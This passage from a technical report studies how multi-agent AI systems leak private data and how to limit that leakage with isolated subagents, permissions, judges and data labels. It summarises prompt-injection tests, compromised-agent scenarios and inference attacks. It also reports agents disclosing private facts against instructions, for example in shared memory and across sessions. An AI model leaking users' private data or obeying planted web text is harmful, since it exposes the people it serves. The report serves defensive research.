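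The subagent should return very little when it finishes. In LCM, it returns only its final answer, and its intermediate tool calls stay in its own window. This keeps the web pages away from the main agent, but the final answer can still contain text planted in a page. For Ana's search, the program could accept only a list of names, addresses, phone numbers and opening hours, with a length limit on each. It could then pass the chosen clinic's details directly to the booking subtask, so the main agent, which can read about her surgery, never has to read text from the web.

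### Writing the limits into code

A developer can enforce part of this division with a programming language. In *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an agent's action is a gap in a program that a model fills with code when execution reaches it. The surrounding program specifies the type of result the code must return. A compiler checks the model's code before any of it runs, and the code may use only the variables, functions and tools available at that point in the program.

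By default, this gives a subagent more information, because a nested call can use everything its parent could plus whatever the parent has worked out since. To isolate a subagent, the developer puts the call inside a separate function. The code that fills the gap can then use the function's own inputs but none of the caller's local variables. For Ana's search, such a function might look like this:

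```
def findClinics(need: Treatment, area: District, language: Language): List[Clinic] =
  agent("Find clinics that match these criteria")
```

The first line is the function's signature, which lists its inputs and the type of its result. If the calling program stores the surgeon's message in a local variable called `surgeonEmail`, the compiler rejects any code inside `findClinics` that refers to it, and the model has to try again. The result also has to be a list of clinics, so the subagent can't return a free-form essay.

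The choice of input types matters because it limits what the caller can pass to the subagent. Zhao and colleagues' example of an isolated subagent takes a single piece of ordinary text as its prompt, so the caller could paste the surgeon's message into it. The caller couldn't do that with `District` and `Language` if they are fixed lists of permitted values.

The signature also doesn't hide definitions at the top level of the program, which every function in the file can reach. If a developer defines a tool for searching Ana's mail there, the subagent may be able to call it. Zhao and colleagues prevent this with an optional Scala feature that makes a tool usable only by code that has been given permission for it. A separate safe mode blocks two ways around the checks. The developer still has to decide which permissions each subagent gets, and the compiler will enforce those permissions even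 if they are badly chosen.

Zhao and colleagues tested the permissions with 949 prompt injection attempts against each of two models, giving each agent only the permissions its task required. Seven succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and one against o4-mini. An attacker can still steer a model into misusing a permission that the task needs. The tests covered the permissions as a whole, so they don't show how much an isolating signature contributes.

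The drawback is that the model has to write valid Scala. On 392 customer service tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. That loss of 14 percentage points is substantial, although Zhao and colleagues describe the results as on par. Hiding information probably explains little of the loss, since each conversation ran in one shared session where everything from earlier turns stayed available. The compiler rejected 22.4% of this model's attempts on the retail tasks, and even a successful retry takes time and money.

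### What separate windows still share

Most agent software has no compiler to check what a subagent can reach, and its defaults can grant broad access. In *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation in office work, subagents inherit the parent's tools and workspace permissions for the task unless their configuration overrides them. Several subagents, including the one that researches the web, are read-only, so they can't create, change, delete or send anything. This protects the user's files from damage but not from disclosure, because a subagent that can read a private file and request web pages can put the file's contents into a web address it requests.

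According to the Claude Code handbook, an ordinary subagent starts with a fresh context window, but a "fork" inherits everything in its parent's window, and the default settings let Claude start a fork by itself. Some of the parent's permission modes, including the one in which an interactive session normally starts, also override a stricter mode set for the subagent. A developer who wants isolation therefore has to choose the type of subagent explicitly and check what it can do under each of the parent's modes.

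Memory can carry information between context windows that otherwise share nothing. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a legal research agent that learns the identity of a sealed witness while helping one attorney on Monday. On Friday it reveals the name to an attorney from another team who asked about something else. The agent had permission to learn the name, and Friday's session on its own looks like ordinary help. Siu and colleagues point out that tests that reset an agent between tasks cannot detect this kind of leak.

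Ana's agents could do the same with a shared notes file. If the calendar subtask writes "free after 3, physio for knee surgery" and the search subtask reads the file, the detail about the surgery reaches the search subtask even though the two have separate context windows.

### One agent, a hub or a group of peers

PiSAs is the most detailed test of dividing information among agents. Gupta and colleagues wrote 265 scenarios in nine families of workplace tasks, such as scheduling meetings, rating a security incident or deciding whether a hospital patient can go home. Written rules determine the correct decision in each scenario. The needed facts are the smallest set that settles that decision, and all other facts count as inappropriate, so every task can be solved without disclosing an inappropriate fact.

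Gupta and colleagues compared three layouts for a task in which one employee is responsible for a decision and coworkers hold some of the facts. In the first, one agent has access to everyone's information. In the hub layout, each employee has an agent that holds only that employee's information, and all messages go through a coordinator. The peer layout divides the information in the same way, but each agent writes directly to whichever coworker's agent seems most useful.

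The researchers tested eight models in every layout, with a strict instruction to protect privacy. As in the filter experiment, an agent wrote a summary and based its decision on it. The researchers counted inappropriate facts in the summary and in any messages between agents, including a fact if it appeared in at least one of three runs. The table gives averages over the eight models. Several of these averages were calculated for this report from each model's results.

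| Measure | One agent | Hub | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate facts disclosed | 36.8% | 26.4% | 19.0% |
| Hidden facts that reached the wrong colleague's agent | All, by design | 15.3% | 16.3% |
| Needed facts gathered | 96.0% | 70.0% | 56.9% |
| Tasks solved | 71.9% | 48.9% | 53.4% |
| Messages between agents per run | None | 12.5 | 11.2 |
| Cost of running the agents, per run | $0.05 | $0.33 | $0.15 |

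Dividing the information reduced inappropriate disclosure, in large part because the agents shared less of everything. When results are averaged over the three runs instead of counted across all of them, inappropriate disclosure was 40% lower with a hub than with one agent, and the hub gathered 27% fewer needed facts. With peers, inappropriate disclosure was 59% lower and 41% fewer needed facts were gathered. Inappropriate disclosure fell by more than the number of needed facts, so the divided systems were also somewhat more selective.

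Much of that silence comes from a strict privacy instruction. In a further experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, the hub gathered 87.5% of the needed facts without a privacy instruction and 55.4% with the strict one. But agents that talk freely also pass on private facts in their messages. The hub disclosed 45.6% of the inappropriate facts without the instruction and 17.6% with it.

The cost in completed tasks depended heavily on the model:

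| Model | Layout | Inappropriate facts disclosed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | One agent | 40.3% | 83.3% |
| | Hub | 18.1% | 71.2% |
| | Peers | 11.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | One agent | 19.3% | 76.3% |
| | Hub | 15.6% | 33.7% |
| | Peers | 11.9% | 41.9% |

With peers, Fable and Astra disclosed about the same share of inappropriate facts, but Fable solved far more tasks. Missing facts don't explain Astra's sharp drop in solved tasks. It gathered 78.4% of the needed facts through the hub, while Claude Sonnet 5 gathered only 55.3% and still solved 54.1% of the tasks. Astra also exchanged more messages than any other model in the hub layout, so it may have had trouble coordinating, but Gupta and colleagues don't investigate the cause. Developers can't assume that a model that works well alone will work well in a team.

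Every layout failed in most runs. Gupta and colleagues count a run as failed if the system disclosed an inappropriate fact, let a fact reach the wrong colleague, or missed a needed fact. Even the best combination, Astra with peers, failed in 79.6% of runs.

In one of the scheduling scenarios, an employee called Eli can't attend a meeting on Monday because of a legal consultation or on Tuesday because of cancer treatment, and a medical condition rules out one of the rooms. The single agent listed all these reasons in its summary. In the hub layout, Eli's agent gave "prior commitment" as the reason for Monday, but it called Tuesday's a medical appointment and explained that the room's ventilation had caused medical episodes. The coordinator had practically invited these details by asking for any constraints, preferences or other context it should know about. It could have asked only which times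 and rooms were possible.

Both systems produced the correct schedule. The single agent disclosed less in its final message, calling the room unsuitable without giving the reason, while the hub mentioned a documented health requirement. Gupta and colleagues score the summary to catch what the system passes to its decision stage, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the person who receives the final message learns less.

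The percentages also warrant caution. The main comparison apparently used 90 of the 265 scenarios, ten from each family. The PiSAs benchmark is also evidently stricter than most people would be. Human annotators agreed with its labels on 86.5% of the facts they checked, and in 80 of the 81 disagreements they accepted a fact that PiSAs marks as inappropriate.

A more serious problem is that GPT-5.6 Sol's single-agent results are inconsistent. In the main comparison, it disclosed 24.8% of the inappropriate facts and gathered 97.0% of the needed ones. In the further experiment, on 36 scenarios with the same strict instruction, it disclosed 6.5% and gathered 81.4%. By that second result, a single agent would disclose less than either the hub (17.6%) or the peers (10.3%), which reverses the main finding for this model. The difference between the two single-agent results is too large to be chance,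 and Gupta and colleagues don't explain it. It also weakens the filter results, because the filters apparently ran on a sample of that size, and they removed almost nothing from a starting point of 6.5%.

PiSAs can't show what would happen to Ana, because its setup differs from hers. In PiSAs, the information belongs to several people, and an agent that needs a fact has to get it from a colleague's agent. Ana's main agent already has her facts and has to choose which ones to pass to a search subagent. The drop in solved tasks in PiSAs is partly due to the difficulty of finding out who knows what, which Ana's system wouldn't face. But a browsing subagent may encounter strangers trying to extract information, whereas the agents in PiSAs don't browse the web on one person's behalf and deal only with cooperative colleagues.

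### Facts that look relevant

GPT-5.6 Sol's difficulty with facts that seem connected to the task is common to all eight models and all three layouts. Distractors are facts that only look relevant, such as Parker's wish to avoid a room where he once argued with his bosses, and attached details are private reasons like Eli's cancer treatment. The table gives the average disclosure rates:

| Type of fact | One agent | Hub | Peers |
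|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor | 70.4% | 50.2% | 38.3% |
| Attached detail | 45.6% | 34.4% | 27.6% |
| Personal fact | 1.1% | 2.7% | 0.9% |

Models hardly ever disclosed personal facts in any layout, except for Kimi K2.5, which disclosed 18.0% of them through the hub and accounts for most of that column's average. For the other models, a separate window that only keeps out unrelated facts, such as a divorce, would prevent few disclosures in this kind of task.

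Distractors are much harder to leave out. Even Fable, which solved the most tasks as a single agent, put 88.7% of the distractors in its summary. Some of these disclosures are understandable, since a considerate human scheduler might want to know that Parker would rather avoid the room, and the benchmark itself set the rule that makes sharing this inappropriate. But the pattern means that an orchestrator choosing facts for a subagent will probably make most of its mistakes with facts that seem useful. For Ana's search, it is more likely to include the date of her surgery than her quarrel with her sister.

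When sensitive details are attached to information the agent needs, it helps to give the agent a version it can safely repeat. In 25 scenarios about assigning software work, GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed 18.0% of the facts that were inappropriate to share when it had only the original wording. A warning that the details were sensitive lowered this only to 16.5%. Adding a clean version alongside the original, such as "unavailable from 10 to 11", lowered it to 4.9%. The share of tasks solved rose from 26.7% to 42.7%, although the margins of error are wide.

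The message that delegates a subtask can contain the clean version without the original. Gupta and colleagues wrote the clean version themselves, but in a working system a model would have to produce it from the same tangled note that caused the problem.

### Memory moves the problem

Gupta and colleagues also gave the agents memory, using GPT-5.6 Sol with the strict privacy instruction. Private memory is a set of notes that only one agent can read. Shared memory is a store that every agent can read and write. The hybrid version has both. The results for the hub layout were:

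| Memory | Messages per run | Needed facts gathered | Inappropriate facts disclosed | Hidden facts within the wrong colleague's reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 58.9% | 16.1% | 11.0% |
| Private | 12.3 | 54.3% | 13.7% | 10.1% |
| Shared | 5.7 | 66.4% | 12.4% | 34.8% |
| Hybrid | 6.1 | 65.5% | 11.8% | 36.5% |

With shared memory, the agents sent fewer than half as many messages, found more of the needed facts and disclosed fewer inappropriate ones. But the shared store also held facts that some colleagues weren't supposed to have, and those colleagues' agents could read it. The same happened with peers, where shared memory raised the share of exposed facts from 13.4% to 34.4%.

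The agents had explicit instructions to write only what every team member was authorized to see and to leave out anything doubtful, but about a third of the hidden facts still ended up in the shared store. A developer who monitored only the messages would have concluded that privacy had improved.

With private memory, hidden facts in the agents' working context fell from 11.0% to 0.8%, but 9.4% appeared in their private notes. Deleting a conversation does little good if the agent has already copied the sensitive part into a file it will read later. Gupta and colleagues cleared all memory after each run, so the figures don't include leaks from one run into a later one, such as the sealed witness resurfacing on Friday.

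For Ana's agents, the simplest fix is to give the web search no memory, because a list of clinics doesn't depend on anything the agent learned last month. If the booking subtask needs to remember that she prefers afternoon appointments, the program can keep that preference in a separate store that no other subtask has to read or write.

### What splitting costs or gains apart from privacy

Developers disagree about whether to split work among agents even when privacy isn't a concern. Cognition's *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, a 2025 essay from a company that makes coding agents, argues that subagents misunderstand their work when they don't know how the main agent arrived at it. Copying the user's original request into each window isn't enough, because earlier conversation and tool results also affect what the request means. Cognition therefore recommends sharing the full record of what each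 agent has done, which is nearly the opposite of what privacy requires.

A result from information theory supports part of this argument. Let *X* be everything the main agent knows, *M* the delegating message it writes from *X*, and *Y* the correct answer. The data processing inequality states that

*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X*)

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Summarizing *X* can lose information about the answer but can never add any. The same inequality holds if a private fact *S* takes the place of *Y*, and in that case the loss is welcome. A good delegating message preserves nearly everything about the answer and almost nothing about the private fact. This is easy for Ana's quarrel with her sister. It is impossible for her knee, because the right choice of clinic depends on it.

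*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) uses the inequality to predict that handovers will hurt performance, and tests this on questions that take several connected steps to answer. With the same number of tokens (words or parts of words) for reasoning, single agents matched or beat multi-agent systems in all three model families tested. However, the inequality describes an ideal reader, and real models can get distracted. In *The Delegation Danger Band*, Hu (2026) found that some smaller models did worse when a subagent inherited its parent's full conversation, including an outdated conclusion. They acted on the old conclusion even though the evidence they had contained the right answer. Giving a subagent less context can therefore improve accuracy as well as privacy.

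The best-known result in favour of using several agents comes from Anthropic's research system. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4, with subagents running Claude Sonnet 4, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. When asked to identify the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the system divided the companies among subagents and succeeded, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. Working in parallel cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%.

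Anthropic reports that its agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. It also acknowledges that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. This largely explains why its result differs from that of the controlled comparison, in which the single agent could use just as many tokens. Both results come from models that are now old, and additional agents may improve newer models less.

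Partitioning for privacy doesn't have to be this expensive, because it doesn't require many subagents to explore the same question. It can even use fewer tokens than a single agent would. Suppose an errand takes 40 steps, each step adds 1,000 tokens, and the program resends the whole record at every step. One agent then processes 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 820,000 tokens. Four subagents that take ten steps each process 4 × 55,000 = 220,000, plus their instructions and reports. Providers often charge less for text a model has processed before, so the saving in money would be smaller.

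PiSAs shows the opposite, with costs about three times as high for peers and six times as high for a hub. Its single agent had no long task to do because it held all the facts from the start, whereas the divided agents needed a dozen messages to get them. So splitting is likely to cost more when the agents must keep consulting each other, and less when each can work alone for a long time. A new window also causes a short delay while the model processes its instructions. *SmoothAgent* (2026) reduces this delay by preparing the subagent's window piece by piece while the main agent is still writing the message.

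Similarly, Anthropic considers multi-agent systems a poor fit for work in which all agents need the same information or depend heavily on one another, such as most coding. Web research divides well because one search can usually run without information from another. In Ana's case, the subtask that most needs isolation for privacy is also among the easiest to separate.

Cognition has since moved some way towards this position. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that the company now uses several agents on a task successfully as long as only one of them makes changes. Systems in which many agents write in parallel still see little use, because their decisions about style and unusual cases conflict. Letting only one agent make changes would also suit Ana's errand. The search and the calendar check can run at the same time, since neither changes anything, and both return results in a fixed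 format before the booking starts. If the clinic has no free slot that matches, the program can send the booking subtask another clinic from the list without starting a new search or passing the search subtask the reason the first clinic didn't work.

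## Following information beyond the first recipient

A subtask can pass on the facts it receives, but a filter such as AirGapAgent's minimizer checks only the first transfer. *Judging Before Propagation* (Wu, Delattre and Cao, 2026) distinguishes three ways a disclosure can go wrong, all of which could arise from Ana's stay in Lyon.

A direct disclosure is inappropriate in itself, as when Ana's agent tells her manager about her surgery. A cumulative disclosure builds up over several messages. The agent might ask the hotel for a room near the lift, then for a shower without a step, then for ice every evening. Each request is common, but a receptionist who has read all three can guess that Ana has had leg surgery. An onward disclosure, which Wu and colleagues call transitive, starts with a recipient who is allowed to have the information. Ana's booking subagent has to know that she wants knee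 rehabilitation. If it passes the whole booking to the subagent that updates her work calendar, her colleagues can read about her treatment.

A check on one message can catch only the direct disclosure. Catching the other two also requires information about what the recipient has already learned and where the fact will go next.

### What agents pass to one another

In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured how much private information moves between agents in 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. In one healthcare workflow they audited, a scheduling agent returned an appointment confirmation with no leaked information, but its message to a verification agent contained the patient's complete medical record. The typical scenario had 29 private fields, and the task needed three of them.

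Across 4,979 runs with two agents, an unneeded field leaked into the final output in 27.2% of runs, into messages between the agents in 68.8%, and into their shared memory in 46.7%. A single agent doing the same tasks leaked one into its final output in 43.2% of runs. Splitting the work therefore reduced leaks in the final output but increased the sharing of private data where users don't see it.

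In 41.7% of runs, an internal message or memory leaked information but the final output did not. This is a share of all runs, though El Yagoubi and colleagues describe it as the share of violations that an audit of final outputs would miss. Since 68.9% of runs leaked somewhere, such an audit would miss about 60% of the runs that leaked.

These figures come from 2024 models, and they count any unneeded field that one trusted agent sends another, even if no outsider sees it. El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks data minimization and raises the risk of a breach but is not itself a breach. The leak rate is also uncertain, because in a smaller test without attacks, internal messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of runs, depending on the framework. The researchers attribute the difference to attacks in the main test, but that test's attack-free scenarios leaked in 69.3% of runs.

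A program that removed unneeded fields from internal messages and memory reduced internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4% in 120 scenarios, while task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. The program used the benchmark's list of permitted fields, which a real system wouldn't have. When the researchers barred the agents from sharing any sensitive data, success fell to between 35% and 65%.

*AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark unrelated to AgentCIScope, follows 62 tasks through four stages: the user's instruction, the agent's queries, the tools' replies and the final output. In one task, a user called Emma asks her assistant to tell her manager that she is sick, and her calendar and mailbox also return fertility appointments and emails about IVF. Depending on the model, 24% to 40% of final outputs leaked information, but 82% to 94% of tasks had a violation at some stage,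 mostly in Emma's instructions or the tools' replies. Whether all of these are violations is debatable, because Emma's own agent is receiving her calendar. The unneeded data matters most if the same context window will later be open to strangers, or if the model's provider shouldn't have the data.

Adding agents mainly changes who receives a fact. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, reran 485 of AgentLeak's scenarios with up to ten agents. The share of scenarios with any unauthorized disclosure stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%. Without any attack, a protected fact reached one of the added agents in 35.3% of scenarios when seven agents worked around a coordinator, about 45% when they were peers, and 49.9% in a two-level hierarchy. Going from four peers to ten made almost no difference. These rates may not carry over to other software, since the framework alone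 changed leakage by a factor of 150.

Ogundoyin and Ikram also built a filter that checks whether the recipient may have a value, rather than whether the value is sensitive. It preserved 94.1% of authorized disclosures, compared with 20.5% for a filter that removed every sensitive value it found, and it protected privacy almost as well. Of the remaining leaks, 95.5% occurred because the detector hadn't recognized the value. Checking the recipient reduces needless blocking, but it doesn't help a program find a fact that an agent has reworded.

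### Harmless pieces that combine

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives an example with three company agents. One can match customer numbers to names, another can match them to purchases, and the third holds insurance claims. No agent's answer reveals much on its own, but someone who questions all three can work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test and is probably worried about his heart.

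The researchers tested defences in 119 scenarios, using some combinations of information that reveal something sensitive and others that are useful and harmless. Each cell gives the share of sensitive inferences prevented, then the share of harmless inferences that still succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reasons about the question alone | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
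| Each agent also estimates what the questioner knows and wants | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Agents share their histories, and any one can veto an answer | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

In the first row, the two figures for Qwen add up to 100%, as do the two for Gemini. Sensitive combinations therefore succeeded exactly as often as harmless ones, so these models could not tell them apart by reasoning about each question alone. The veto worked much better, but it requires the agents to share their earlier answers. Every agent then holds the same pieces the questioner has been collecting, which is dangerous if one of them is compromised.

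These figures are close to the worst case, because Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan for whom to ask and in what order. Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for the same effect in 179,098 ordinary messages between agents and combinations, and could not confirm any case in which someone could rebuild a withheld fact from pieces that didn't contain it. Disclosures also didn't build up steadily, since about 60% of first disclosures in the agents' communications came between the first and third turns.

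The two results are compatible because Patil and colleagues designed their facts to be pieced together, while many of AgentLeak's protected values, such as account numbers, can't be worked out from anything else. Health conditions, however, can often be inferred from other details. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had assistants handle routine requests, such as booking a hotel for a user with diabetes. In one reply, the assistant asked for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast without naming the condition.

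When told to protect privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the sensitive attribute in fewer than 1% of cases. Another model could still identify the attribute within three guesses in 16.2% to 25.2% of cases. To get these figures, Huang and colleagues subtracted the guesses that succeeded without any sensitive memory. They counted a case if any of five replies gave the attribute away, so the risk from one reply is lower. The assistant could often have avoided the problem by leaving out the reason for its request, for example by asking only whether the room had a fridge.

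### Adding up the leakage

To limit cumulative disclosure, Xie and Li (2026), in *OCELOT*, propose a leakage budget for everything an agent does during a task, because individually harmless releases add up across recipients who may pool what they know. In *PLANTWIN*, a design for agents that plan with a remote model, a program on the user's side enforces a similar limit over several turns.

A budget has to measure each message against the earlier ones. Suppose Ana's agent writes to a colleague that her appointment is on the same day as the conference dinner, and later that the dinner is on Tuesday. Neither message alone reveals the day of the appointment, but together they do. If *S* is the secret, *A* and *B* are the messages, and *I* again measures how much one quantity reveals about another, then

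*I*(*S*; *A*, *B*) = *I*(*S*; *A*) + *I*(*S*; *B* | *A*)

The last term is what *B* reveals to someone who already has *A*. A budget that measured *B* alone would not count this information, so the system needs a record of what each recipient knows.

In *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Asif and Amiri (2026) study a chain of *N* agents. Each agent *i* has a secret *S*ᵢ, receives the previous agent's output and produces an output *O*ᵢ that reveals at most ε about *S*ᵢ. Asif and Amiri prove that the last output reveals at most (2ᴺ − 1)ε about all the secrets together, or 31ε for five agents. They conclude that leakage can grow exponentially along a chain.

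The bound is correct but much looser than it has to be. Splitting off the last agent's secret gives

*I*(*O*_N; *S*₁, …, *S*_N) = *I*(*O*_N; *S*_N) + *I*(*O*_N; *S*₁, …, *S*_N−1 | *S*_N)

The first term is at most ε. The second is at most *I*(*O*_N−1; *S*₁, …, *S*_N−1), because the last agent learns about the earlier secrets only through the output it receives, and its own secret is independent of them. Repeating this step for each earlier agent gives a total of at most *N*ε. Under Asif and Amiri's own assumptions, five agents can therefore leak at most 5ε, not 31ε.

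Their experiments don't show exponential growth either. They measured average leakage per agent, not the total in the final output. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model answering medical questions, this average rose from 0.49 to 1.05 as the chain grew from two agents to five. Training the agents to reveal less reduced the five-agent figure to 0.14, while the share of questions answered correctly fell from 87% to 81%.

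Leakage can still add up, so a limit that looks safe for one agent may be unsafe for a long chain. Both bounds also assume that the secrets are unrelated, which is rarely true of one person's records. For example, an agent could infer a good deal about Ana's surgery from her painkillers.

### Judging the whole route in advance

Wu and colleagues' design, Task-Graph Contextual Integrity, deals with cumulative and onward disclosure together. It starts from a graph of the planned subtasks. Each node is an agent with its assigned subtask, and each arrow is a transfer the plan calls for, with a rule about its purpose. Two agents that could exchange messages have an arrow between them only if the plan requires one. In Ana's errand, one arrow runs from her stored facts to the booking subagent, and another runs from the booking subagent to the calendar subagent.

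The system also keeps a record, *D*(*v*), of what each recipient *v* has received. As a precaution, the working version also includes facts that *v* is cleared to receive but hasn't yet received. Writing to a store that several agents can read should count as a transfer to all of them, as the PiSAs results on shared memory suggest.

When an agent requests a fact *x*, the system traces the route *P* that *x* could take through the graph. A language model acting as judge then examines each transfer, using the five parameters of contextual integrity, the recipient's subtask and the recipient's record. The rule is:

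*x may travel along P only if, for every transfer u → v in P, sending x from u to v is appropriate given D(v).*

Wu and colleagues offer two ways to apply it. In Full-Scope mode, *P* includes every agent downstream, and the system withholds the fact at the source if any transfer would be inappropriate. The booking subagent would never learn that Ana needs knee rehabilitation, because the calendar subagent might receive the fact later. In Auto-Region mode, the system shares the fact as far as is appropriate and removes it before it goes further. The booking subagent gets the fact, and a gate between the two subagents removes it from any message to the calendar subagent.

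The gate splits a message into sentences and looks for the fact's exact words. Two small local models then search for sentences that express it in other words. The gate removes what they find, checks the rest again, and blocks the whole message if it can't separate the fact cleanly. It doesn't inspect messages on arrows with nothing to remove. It stops any message that isn't in the plan.

### What the test found

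Wu and colleagues tested the design on MAPLE-Bench, their own set of 144 cases from healthcare, finance, human resources and everyday life. Each case has four agents. One is compromised in 108 cases, and two are in the other 36. The agents have 30 invented facts, some shared and some held separately, and need seven of these facts to answer five multiple-choice questions. In one case, they have to find a slot for a rehabilitation call by combining the patient's availability with the clinic's timetable.

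The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.6 Luna was the judge. The second column counts every delivery of a fact to someone who shouldn't have it, including repeats.

| Protection | Unauthorized disclosures per run | Different improper facts that reached compromised agents | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.84 | 2.90 | 81.0% |
| Check when a fact leaves memory, using the recipient's record | 10.47 | 1.58 | 83.3% |
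| Check at every transfer | 6.11 | 0.99 | 80.7% |
| Release, then remove at the boundary | 1.49 | 0.35 | 80.0% |
| Block at the source | 0.62 | 0.16 | 77.9% |

A check at every transfer still allowed 6.11 disclosures, most of them onward ones. This is surprising, because such a check should in principle stop a fact wherever sharing it becomes inappropriate. Wu and colleagues don't explain the failure, but it probably comes from having to recognize a fact after an agent has reworded it, which also limited Ogundoyin and Ikram's filter. A judge that works from the graph can assess the stored fact before any agent handles it. That would explain why blocking at the source beat removal at the boundary, which still depends on recognizing the fact in a message. A label that stayed attached to the fact would avoid the need to recognize it.

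The judging used about 133,000 tokens per run for removal at the boundary and 145,000 for blocking at the source. Blocking used more because agents that lacked a fact queried memory again. In the earlier estimate, Ana's four subagents processed 220,000 tokens for a whole errand, so judging on this scale would increase that total by more than half.

The loss in correct answers stays small only with a good judge. When Claude Haiku 4.5 also did the judging, the score fell from 81.0% without protection to 68.4% with removal at the boundary and 62.2% with blocking at the source. Wrong rejections add up over a long route, because a fact gets through only if the judge approves every transfer. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of proper transfers and its errors are independent, a fact that needs four transfers gets through only 81% of the time.

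Multiple-choice scores also understate the loss, because an agent that knows nothing can still guess about one answer in four correctly. Guessing would not help it fill in a clinic's booking form. If the agents guessed whenever they lacked a fact, a score of 81.0% means they knew about 75% of the answers, and 62.2% means they knew about 50%.

### When the plan changes or the fact leaves the system

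The graph stays fixed while a task runs, and Wu and colleagues leave replanning to future work. Ana's errand could easily change halfway if, for example, the first clinic has no free slot. The agent would then need to contact a second clinic that wasn't in the plan, and the gate would block the message. The system could draw a new graph and judge the facts again, but it can't take back facts it released under the old graph.

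The judge's task was also easier than it would be with a real mailbox, because Wu and colleagues divided the invented information into separate facts and supplied the norms for each transfer. Somebody would have to supply those norms for Ana, and a judge reading her mail would first have to separate the clinic's address from the diagnosis in the same sentence. The comparison is also limited because no public version of OCELOT was available to test against.

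Counting facts before they reach a recipient is safe only if extra knowledge never makes a disclosure more appropriate, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge in their assumptions. Under contextual integrity, extra knowledge sometimes can. For example, a physiotherapist may receive Ana's scan only if they already have the surgeon's referral. A system that counted the referral before it was delivered could approve sending the scan too soon.

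The record of who knows what is a detailed file on Ana. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), a study of agents with lasting memory, points out that such a record can leak through the agent's dealings with outside services or through unauthorized access. The judge can also expose her information, because it reads each fact along with the recipient's history. If the judge is a remote model, its provider receives even the facts it blocks. Running the judge on Ana's device would solve this, but a model small enough to run there may be the kind of weak judge that blocks too much.

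Ana's gates can't control a fact once it enters another company's systems. *MNC* (2026) describes disclosure contracts, which the application issues to limit both what a message contains and what the receiver may do with it. A program can enforce such a contract within one application, but outside it the contract depends on the recipient's cooperation, as Do Not Track did.

Ana's system could therefore use both of Wu and colleagues' modes. Removal at the boundary suits transfers between her own subagents, because those transfers all pass through her gates. Before a fact leaves the system, the agent has to consider who else the recipient can be expected to share it with. If the clinic passes its bookings to a company that sends reminders, the agent can leave the reason for the visit blank.

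## Enforcing the rule with labels on data

A gate between two subagents can remove a fact only if it detects the fact, and agents often reword what they pass on. Information-flow control doesn't depend on detecting the fact, because a program labels each piece of data as it enters the system, copies the label to anything derived from that data, and checks the labels before each action. A summary of the surgeon's message would then carry the same restrictions as the message, even if the two had no words in common.

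Computer scientists have studied this use of labels since the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI agents in a Microsoft design called FIDES. FIDES is mainly meant to stop prompt injection, but it can also track who may read each piece of data, which the rule for subtasks requires.

### How labels combine

A FIDES label has two parts. The confidentiality part lists who may read the data. The integrity part lists who could have written the data or, in the simpler version the researchers tested, marks it as trusted or untrusted.

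Suppose Ana's agent reads the surgeon's message, which only Ana and the surgeon may read, and an email from the conference organizers, which only Ana and the organizers may read. It then writes a summary of both. Only Ana may read the summary, because nobody else may read both sources. But the surgeon and the organizers could both have influenced what it contains. In general, if *z* is derived from *x* and *y*:

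readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

writers(*z*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

When data is combined, the set of readers can only shrink and the set of possible writers can only grow, so the result is never less restricted than any of its inputs. In the simpler version, anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted.

Language models make this harder because it is difficult to tell which parts of a context window influenced a particular sentence. FIDES therefore gives everything the model writes the combined label of the whole window. Once the agent has read the surgeon's message, anything it writes, even a remark about the weather in Lyon, can be shown only to Ana and the surgeon. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists as an open problem how to choose which parts of a window to label separately. Restrictive labels tend to spread as a task goes on, although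 simulations in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) suggest that assigning sensitive tool calls to particular agents reduces the damage.

Before each tool call, an ordinary program compares the labels with a policy. One basic policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced it. Another allows the agent to send data to a group of recipients *R* only if every one of them may read it:

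*R* ⊆ readers(data)

Because an ordinary program makes the comparison, a persuasive web page can't change the result.

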